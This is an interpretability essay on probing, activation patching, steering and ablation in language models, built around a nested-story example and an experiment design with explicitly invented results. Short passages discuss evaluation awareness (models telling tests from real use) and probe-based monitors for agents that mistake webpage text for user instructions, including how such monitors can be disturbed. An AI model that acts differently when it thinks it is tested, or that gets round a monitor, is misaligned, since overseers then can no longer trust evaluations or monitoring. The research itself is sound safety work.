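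Models also appear to have information about constraints that they don't use. When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models have answered "walk", even though the car has to be there. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports that probes detected whether such a constraint applied, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in gpt-oss-20b.

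The researchers then patched the last token's activation from a prompt that stated the constraint into one that left it implicit. The patch raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to the tempting wrong one by 6.4 in Qwen, but lowered it by 0.07 in gpt-oss-20b. Li and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss-20b represents the constraint but fails to use it when choosing an answer.

The 88% result is weaker evidence for "knows" than it appears, because the probe learned to separate the original prompts from versions edited so that the constraint no longer applied. It might have detected the edits rather than whether the constraint applied. The patch's null result is also hard to interpret. When the prompt stated the constraint outright, gpt-oss-20b answered correctly 94% of the time, up from 77%, so that information does affect its answers. The patch changed only one token at one layer,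 and Li and colleagues accept that a wider patch might have worked. The model also normally reasons before answering, so its preference immediately after the prompt may be a poor guide to its final answer.

Research on whether a model treats a prompt as a test or as real use has found a similar split. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used probes to separate the two kinds of prompt in all six models they studied, but the probe scores were almost unrelated to whether a model mentioned being tested. Steering along the probes' directions still made such remarks more common, by amounts that varied between models. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, also trained successful probes, but steering along a probe's direction hardly changed the behaviour they were testing. As in Devbunova's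 experiments, format may explain part of the probes' success.

### Why an intervention can have no effect

The model may hold more than one copy of the information. Suppose two numbers, $a$ and $b$, are both +1 for Mara's journey and −1 for her tale, and a later layer answers "stone" whenever $a + b$ is positive. On a question about the journey, setting $a$ to zero leaves a sum of 1, and the answer is still "stone". Setting $b$ to zero instead gives the same result. An experimenter who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although setting both to zero would leave a sum that no longer distinguishes the journey from the tale.

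Self-repair can produce the same null result without a second active copy. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components, which normally do little but become active when researchers ablate another component. Studying the model on unedited text would not reveal them. One way to check is to repeat the ablation while holding later components at their original activations. If the answer now changes, those components had been compensating.

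The intervention may also be in the wrong place. In Prakash and colleagues' stories about what characters can see, patching only the relevant sentence or only the question did nothing at some layers, but patching both at those layers worked. A layer-by-layer search at one token would have missed this.

Non-linear coding mainly causes the opposite mismatch, where a probe fails to decode information that the model uses. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for the journey, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for the tale, all equally often. The product of the two numbers is 1 for the journey and −1 for the tale, and an MLP can compute something equivalent. But the average activation is (0, 0) at both levels, so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction to steer along or remove. No linear probe can classify all four cases correctly either. Dawlah and colleagues tried non-linear probes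 on the workspace for this reason, but those also did no better than probes on a random subspace.

The effects of different features can also cancel out. In the study of truth features, ablating 96 shared features changed 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 changed only 10%, because the additional features had the opposite effect.

Finally, an edit can put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. How the model responds, or whether it responds at all, may then reveal little about how it normally works.

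### What a null result permits

Dawlah and colleagues decided in advance how to classify their steering results, which kept them from treating every failure as evidence of absence.

| Verdict | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | A clear effect beyond that of the controls, in most sentence types | The edit affects roles |
| Indistinguishable from controls | A consistent effect, but no larger than that of the controls | The effect isn't specific to roles |
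| Clean negative | No significant effect, with a narrow margin of error | Evidence against an effect |
| Strength failure | The edit barely moved the output, or moved it no more than the controls did | No conclusion |

In all three models, the results of the role edits were "indistinguishable from controls". To check that their editing method worked, the researchers also swapped one person's identity for another's, but this had almost no effect in any model. They therefore accept that the role edits may have been too weak.

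A narrow margin of error takes more examples than one might expect. If a patch changes none of $n$ answers, the highest true rate $p$ still compatible with this at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

With 20 stories, $p$ is about 14%. With 100 stories, it is about 3%.

It also helps to include a patch that is guaranteed to work. As Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?*, replacing the activations at every token of one layer reproduces the donor's answer exactly, as long as the two prompts have the same length and line up. An experimenter can start with this patch and narrow it. If replacing the last token's whole activation changes "stone" to "wooden" but replacing only the probe's direction doesn't, that direction alone is not enough to account for the difference. If replacing the whole activation also has no effect, the information may be elsewhere or in several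 places at once, and a null result for the probe's direction adds little.

After an ablation, the experimenter should train a new probe on the edited activations. If the probe can still decode the fictional level, the ablation left some of the information in place, and unchanged answers don't show that the model doesn't use it. If the edit was strong enough that no reasonable probe can decode the level, and the answers still don't change, then the model doesn't need the information at that token and layer for those questions. The broader claim that the model answers without representing the fictional level requires similar results at other tokens and layers, including from joint ablations.

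### A patch that works through the wrong direction

A successful intervention can mislead as well. Makelov and colleagues show how with a tiny network, adapted here to the bridge. Let $x$ be 1 for the journey and −1 for the tale. The network computes

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

and answers "stone" if $y$ is positive and "wooden" if it is negative. The first number, $h_1$, differs between the levels but has no effect on $y$. The second could affect $y$ but is always zero. Only $h_3$ both differs and matters.

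Suppose we patch activations from a question about the tale, with $h = (-1, 0, -1)$, into a question about the journey, with $h = (1, 0, 1)$.

| Patched part | New activation | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | Stone |
| $h_1$ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | Stone |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | Stone |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | Wooden |
| Direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, −1, 1) | −1 | Wooden |

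The last patch works even though $v$ has no $h_3$ component. The two activations differ by (−2, 0, −2), and the projection of this difference onto $v$ is (−1, −1, 0). Because $v$ combines $h_1$ and $h_2$, the difference in $h_1$ also changes $h_2$, giving it a value it never has in ordinary use. The network then answers "wooden" through a pathway that is normally inactive. This happens even if the donor activation comes from real text, because the patch inserts only part of that activation.

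The researchers found a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands some milk to someone, and it should complete the sentence with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen change in the output. They trained one direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream, each to make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They then removed from each direction the part that later computation could not read directly, much like removing $h_1$ from $v$. The table gives the average percentage reduction in the model's preference for the right name.

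| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Trained direction without the unread part | 14% | 128% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, as expected from the illusion. Patching the whole MLP activation had slightly increased the preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues found other evidence that this direction encodes the order of the names, so they don't reject patching as a method.

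They acknowledge a complication in their small network. Patching everything except $v$ gives (0, 1, −1), so $y = 1$ and the answer stays "stone". By that test, the whole effect of patching comes from $v$. Rotating the axes would make $v$ look like the genuine variable. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, which is some reason to prefer the original description. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues nonetheless dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation.

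Tanyel and Ayvaz study a more general warning sign, which is a trained direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation containing it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

$$\text{effect of whole} \approx \text{effect of part} + \text{effect of the rest}$$

In one test on film reviews, patching the whole activation from one review into another just before the output shifted the model's answer by the full difference between its answers to the two reviews. Patching a single trained direction shifted it three times as far, so the rest of the activation must shift it the opposite way by about twice that difference. The larger effect doesn't show that the direction isolates the concept better.

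The training objective causes most of the excess. Distributed alignment search usually rewards any change that makes the desired answer more likely, without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of patching the whole activation, its effect at the output came close to that target across 14 models. With the usual objective, trained directions worked even at some places where patching the whole activation had no detectable effect.

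This matters for the patches that switched answers between belief and reality, because Steele and colleagues trained those directions to produce the switch. Comparing the effect of patching those directions with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same token would show how much of the directions' effect might come from the training.

### Fitting almost any algorithm to a network

All of these patches use linear directions. A more flexible method might capture a frame that the model encodes non-linearly, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that too much flexibility makes the test meaningless.

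Under *causal abstraction*, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm. An alignment map translates an activation into the algorithm's variables, so that the experimenter can change one variable and translate the result back. If the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task provably matches any network that solves it.

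The key assumption is that every input produces a different activation at every layer. A flexible enough map can then identify the exact story and question from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer after the intervention, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map could appear to find a variable for fictional level in a model that has none, because the map itself would be computing the answer.

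They also trained such maps on the task of choosing between Mary and John. The proposed algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. With a non-linear map, patching gave the predicted answer every time, even in networks with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close only in a fully trained model.

Sutter and colleagues note that their proof shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They call the constructed map a form of extreme overfitting. But the maps they trained succeeded on held-out examples, so an ordinary test set doesn't solve the problem. Stories with a new structure would be a harder test.

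Another reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although there are candidates in small networks trained on single tasks. If that holds generally, the restriction would miss few causal variables. Sutter and colleagues think there is already strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly, so the issue is unresolved.

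The most practical answer is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. In the experiments with names, simpler maps began to work as training progressed, so a simple map that works on the trained model but not on the untrained one is evidence about what the model learned. Even then, the result may not locate the variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

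### When a probe is enough

A probe can give useful warnings even if its direction has no effect on the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* defends general truth directions on these grounds, as possibly good enough for monitoring even if they are poor for steering. For example, a developer may want to know when a coding agent is about to treat text from a webpage as the user's instructions. A probe that reliably predicted this on new webpages would be useful, regardless of which feature it detected.

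The probe has to predict the behaviour rather than a label attached to the prompt. Ye and colleagues' role scores meet this standard better than most, because they predicted what gpt-oss-20b would do before it had written anything. The constraint probes do not meet it, because although they classified prompts with 88–94.5% accuracy, their scores had correlations of only 0.13 and 0.22 with the models' preference for the right answer.

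A monitor that reads information the model doesn't use is also easier to disturb without changing the model's behaviour. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated the features that ranked highly only for the probe, the probe's reading shifted by 24%. Ablating the shared features shifted it by 5% but affected the answers more. A new kind of webpage might shift the reading in the same way, so the developer would need to keep checking the probe against the agent's behaviour. The probe also wouldn't show the developer which part of the model to change to stop the agent from confusing the two speakers.

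## A worked experiment on speaker and fictional level

An experimenter could combine these methods in one test based on the story about Mara. The main step is to patch an activation from a question about one tale into a question about a different journey, and see whether the model switches to the new story's own tale. No published study seems to have done this with a story inside a story, but two come close.

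### The closest existing tests

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, studied a choice much like the one between a story and the real world. A typical prompt states that the capital of France is London, then asks for the capital of France. It also tells the model either to follow this context, which makes "London" the right answer, or to ignore it and answer "Paris". They found a single direction at layer 16 that controlled the choice in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on such prompts.

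Patching that direction doesn't show what information it carries. Both runs contain the same context and question, so the model would answer "Paris" whether the patch copied the donor's answer or its instruction. In a further test, the researchers removed the instruction and set the direction to one of two values, which were the same for every question. The model then gave both right answers for 83% of items, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. These fixed values can't contain "Paris", so they must affect which source the model uses.

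These prompts had no story or speaker, though, and the model had to recall "Paris" from training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that attention heads that favour the context and heads that favour memorised facts can swap roles when the conflict between context and memory changes slightly. An experiment on fiction should therefore also state the real-world fact in the prompt, and should not rely on editing a single head. Lampinen and colleagues did use stories, but then asked about the real world.

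*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on nested belief questions, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks a cake is, by patching between questions that differed in one of the three names. Information about the changed person moved straight from the name to the last token, with little sign that it passed through the other names. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out nested representations along the way.

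They also found that many supposedly nested questions can be answered by a shortcut. In an existing benchmark, 85% of the most deeply nested questions had the same answer as a simpler question about fewer people, or as a question about where the object really was. Every level of Mara's bridge therefore needs its own material.

### The stories

The experimenter would have to write new stories. *NarraBench* (2025) reviewed 78 benchmarks and found that they mostly test what happens in a story and neglect its structure and perspective. This is a base story in its simplest form:

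> The bridge on my street is steel. In this story, Mara crosses an old bridge to reach an inn. "That bridge is stone, and slippery tonight," she tells the guests. Then she makes up a tale about a ferryman's daughter who runs across the same bridge. "The bridge was wooden," says Mara, "and it creaked."

The donor story has a different plot but the same levels.

| | User's street | Mara's journey | Mara's tale |
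|---|---|---|---|
| Base story | Steel | Stone | Wooden |
| Donor story | Concrete | Iron | Rope |

In the full set, the experimenter shuffles the materials so that none is consistently paired with a particular level. Here, "stone", "wooden" and the rest stand for whichever material fills that role in a given story.

The experiment includes the user's steel bridge to rule out a simple signal for "not real", which would apply to both the journey and the tale.

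The stories then vary in three ways.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Order | The journey's bridge comes first, or the tale's bridge does |
| Cue | A storytelling opening such as "once upon a time", a plain opening, or a late reveal |
| Speaker | Mara states both materials, or the narrator states the journey's and Mara states the tale's |

A late reveal works only if the tale comes first, so order and cue give five combinations. Each combination has two speaker versions, which makes ten arrangements. Writing each of the 40 plots in all ten gives 400 base stories.

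A late-reveal story might open with "The girl ran across the wooden bridge with the flood behind her." Several sentences later, Mara admits to the guests that she made the girl up. Because a model can attend only to earlier text, its activation at "wooden" can't encode that the bridge is part of Mara's story. If the model still answers correctly, it must have computed the fictional level at the reveal or later.

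Before patching, the experimenter checks that the model answers correctly about all three bridges in both stories. Minder and colleagues used a similar rule, counting an item only if the model was right under both instructions. If the model fails on a story, the experimenter changes the names and materials and tries again, so that each plot still appears in all ten arrangements.

This selection can bias the sample. The two open models that You and colleagues patched answered only about 10% of nested questions without shortcuts correctly, so a filter would have kept only unusual items. The experimenter should report how many attempts each arrangement needed. If late-reveal stories needed far more attempts than the others, the results would apply only to the few the model could handle.

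### One patch and three answers

Both prompts end with "Answer:". The base question is about the bridge on Mara's journey, and the donor question is about the bridge in her tale. The experimenter replaces the base run's activation at the colon with the donor run's.

| Answer after the patch | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Stone | The patch had no effect |
| Rope | The patch copied the donor's answer |
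| Wooden | The patch redirected the model to the base story's tale |

The answer "wooden" is informative because neither run would have given it alone. The same is true of "beer" in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*.

"Stone" is harder to interpret than it appears in the table, because a patched-in pointer to "rope" could leave the answer unchanged if the base story contains no rope. *Mixing Mechanisms* describes this kind of pointer, which leads directly to one particular word. In its experiment, patching in a pointer to "cod" did not make the model answer "cod" when that word was absent from the base text. The same patch did produce "cod" one layer later, after the donor run had retrieved the word itself. To test for a direct pointer, the experimenter can add a coil of rope by the inn door in a second version of each base story. If "rope" becomes a common answer only in that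 version, the patch carries a direct pointer.

The choice of token also matters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested how Qwen3 models choose rhymes. In the larger models, patching the last word of a line changed the rhyme in the next line, but patching the line break between them had no clear effect. The colon is a safer choice because the model produces its answer there. Patching the colon after the last layer must give "rope", which checks the code. If the answer changes straight from "stone" at one layer to "rope" at the next, the experimenter should also patch the tokens of the question.

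### Separating level from order and speaker

If the journey comes first in both stories, "wooden" could mean the patch carried a pointer to the second material in the story. The experimenter therefore also pairs stories told in opposite orders. The positions below don't count the user's bridge, which always comes first.

| Base story | Donor story | Donor question | If the patch carries level | If it carries order |
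|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, wooden | Iron, rope | Tale | Wooden | Wooden |
| Wooden, stone | Iron, rope | Tale | Wooden | Stone |
| Stone, wooden | Rope, iron | Journey | Stone | Wooden |

In the second row, the donor's answer is the second material in its story, and the second material in the base story is stone, so a pointer to position would leave the answer unchanged. In the last row, such a pointer would change the answer, even though both questions are about the journey.

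The stories must also separate speaker from level. In half of the two-level stories, Mara states both materials, so a record of who is speaking can't select one of them. A second set of 200 stories instead has two speakers at one level. Mara says the bridge outside is stone, and the innkeeper says it is wooden. The base question asks what Mara says.

The experiment applies two kinds of patch to these two-speaker stories. When the donor question asks what the innkeeper says, a patch that carries a record of the speaker should change the answer to "wooden". When the donor question asks about a tale, a patch that carries a record of fictional level should leave the answer as "stone", because the base story contains no tale.

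The donor question must also avoid the words the base story uses for the same thing. If the question uses "the tale", the base story might refer to "something Mara made up". If both used "tale", the patch could carry that word and the model could just find its match in the story.

### The matching probe, steering and ablation

The probe uses the late-reveal stories. Each story is paired with a twin that has the same opening about the girl on the wooden bridge, but in the twin Mara reveals that she saw it happen that morning. Both ask "What was the bridge made of when the girl crossed it?", and the answer is "wooden". The speaker, question, answer and order are the same, so a probe at the colon can tell the twins apart only by the level or the wording of the reveal. To separate these, the experimenter tests the probe on reveals with new wording and compares it with a classifier that uses only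 word counts. A probe at "wooden" in the opening must score exactly 50%, because the twins are identical up to that point.

For steering, the experimenter takes the average activation at the colon for questions about the tale and subtracts the average for questions about the journey. Both averages use only stories in which Mara states both materials, with equal numbers in each order, so the vector shouldn't favour a particular material, speaker or position. The experimenter adds the vector at several strengths to the activations for questions about the journey, then repeats this in the two-speaker stories and with random vectors.

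Ablation has to remove more than the probe's direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted probe directions from small models trained on tasks such as counting brackets, then trained new probes. After one deletion, 58 of 60 new probes were within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Jiang then removed directions until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task this way, compared with under 3% when random subspaces of the same size were removed. The experimenter should remove directions for fictional level until no linear probe can beat chance. The controls are questions about speakers and ten random subspaces, the number of random sets that Liu and colleagues used for each of their ablations.

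A model could also rely on finding the right sentence and make little use of the level, even if a probe can decode it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on nested brackets. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read nesting depth, but removing the depth information didn't reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random block. Further tests suggested that depth still helped direct this attention.

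The experimenter can test for such a route by repeating each successful patch while blocking attention from the colon to "wooden". If the patch works by directing attention to that word, the answer should no longer be "wooden".

### What each explanation predicts

Besides level, speaker and order, the patch could carry the wording of the donor question or the donor's answer. It could also carry an "other answer" signal, which makes the model switch from its first choice to the alternative. The table assumes that Mara states both materials in the two-level stories and that each pair uses the order that separates position from level or speaker.

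| Test | Level | Speaker | Order | Question wording | Copied answer | "Other answer" signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, donor asks about the tale | Wooden | Stone | Stone | Stone | Rope | Wooden |
| Two levels, donor asks about the journey | Stone | Stone | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Stone |
| Two speakers, donor asks about the innkeeper | Stone | Wooden | Stone | Stone | Rope | Wooden |
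| Two speakers, donor asks about a tale | Stone | Stone | Stone | Stone | Rope | Wooden |
| Two levels, steered towards the tale | Wooden | Stone | Stone | Stone | Stone | Wooden |
| Two speakers, steered towards the tale | Stone | Stone | Stone | Stone | Stone | Wooden |
| Probe on the twins | Above chance | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance | Above chance |
| Ablation of level directions | Harms level questions | No specific harm | No specific harm | No specific harm | No specific harm | Harms level and speaker questions |

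No single test identifies a record of level. In several rows, an "other answer" signal would produce the same result as a record of level, and only the two-speaker stories and the ablation distinguish them. A model may also record both level and speaker, in which case the patches in the first and third rows should both produce "wooden".

### What would count as failure

The experimenter chooses the layer and the steering strengths on separate stories, then writes down these criteria before running the test.

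- The central patch fails if "wooden" is the answer in half of the pairs or fewer, either overall or among the pairs with opposite orders.
- It also fails if "wooden" exceeds 10% after a random change, after a donor question about the journey, or in two-speaker stories after a donor question about a tale.
- The probe fails if it beats the word-count classifier by less than 10 percentage points.
- Steering fails at any strength that changes more than 10% of answers in the two-speaker stories.
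- Ablation fails if level questions lose less than 10 points more than speaker questions do, or less than 10 points more than under random ablation.

If patching the last layer doesn't produce "rope", the code is faulty and the experiment says nothing about the model.

### Invented results, step by step

All the results below are invented. Suppose patching the last layer gives "rope" in 398 of 400 pairs, so the code works. At the chosen middle layer, the answers are as follows.

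| Answer | Donor asks about the tale | Donor asks about the journey | Random change of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 61 | 380 | 383 |
| Wooden | 312 | 16 | 12 |
| Donor's own answer | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Steel | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Something else | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The patch redirects 312 of 400 answers, or 78%, compared with 3% for random changes. If the 400 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be

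$$0.78 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{400}} = 0.78 \pm 0.04$$

or 74% to 82%. But each plot appears ten times, and a patch that works in one version will probably work in others. If results from the same plot have a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.2} \approx 1.67$, and the interval becomes 71% to 85%. The correction can matter much more with fewer prompts. *Where's the Plan?* reports a peak effect of 0.74 for its largest model, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.93, because its samples came from only five pairs of prompts.

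Copying can't explain the result, because the model rarely answers "rope". This holds even when a coil of rope hangs by the inn door (17 of 400), which also counts against a direct pointer. Damage alone is also an unlikely explanation, because a patch from a question about the journey disturbs the model in much the same way but produces "wooden" only 4% of the time.

Next, the experimenter splits the 400 pairs by order. The patch redirects 164 of 200 answers when the two stories have the same order and 148 of 200 when they have opposite orders. A pointer to position would have left the opposite-order figure near zero. The eight-point gap could mean that order helps a little, but it is small enough to be chance. In the 200 opposite-order pairs where the donor question is about the journey, a pointer to position would usually produce "wooden", but "wooden" appears only 10 times.

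The speaker makes little difference to the patch's effect. The patch redirects 160 of 200 answers when Mara states both materials and 152 of 200 when the narrator states one of them. It also redirects 57 of the 80 answers in late-reveal stories, so the effect doesn't depend on the model having marked "wooden" as it read the word. Blocking attention from the colon to "wooden" removes the effect in 287 of the 312 successful cases, while blocking attention to "steel" removes it in only 9.

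In the two-speaker stories, patching from a donor question about the innkeeper changes the answer to "wooden" in 138 of 200 cases, compared with only 11 when the donor question is about a tale. The model therefore seems to represent the speaker as well as the fictional level, and the patch from the tale question isn't just a signal to give the other answer.

The probe is right for 91% of twins with new wording, compared with 56% for word counts, and it scores 50% at "wooden", as it must. The probe therefore passes the test, but results from these twins can't show whether it detects a record of level or a signal that marks any departure from the main story.

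The steering results look just as good at first, but less so once the experimenter checks the two-speaker stories. A steering strength of 1 equals the average difference between the two kinds of question.

| Vector | "Wooden" in two-level stories | "Wooden" in two-speaker stories |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the tale, strength 1 | 23% | 3% |
| Towards the tale, strength 4 | 71% | 59% |
| Random, strength 4 | 5% | 4% |

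At strength 4, the vector changes 71% of answers, far more than the random vector does, but it also changes 59% of answers in stories that contain no tale. At that strength it mostly makes the model abandon its first choice, so the 71% alone could be mistaken for evidence of a direction for fictional level. Only the 23% at strength 1 counts as evidence about level, because it comes from a change about as large as the one between ordinary questions.

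For the ablation, the experimenter removes directions until a new probe scores 52%, then asks all the questions again.

| Removed | Level questions right | Speaker questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Level directions | 63% | 94% |
| Random subspaces of the same size | 96% | 97% |

The first row is 100% because the experimenter kept only items that the model answered correctly. Any disturbance can therefore only lower the scores, and removing random subspaces shows how much of a drop to expect from disturbance alone. Removing the level directions lowers accuracy by 33 points more than this on level questions and 3 points more on speaker questions, so the ablation passes. The model still does better than the 50% it would get by guessing between "stone" and "wooden". It may sometimes find the right sentence another way, for example by looking up the ferryman's daughter.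 Questions that don't name or describe anyone in the tale would test this.
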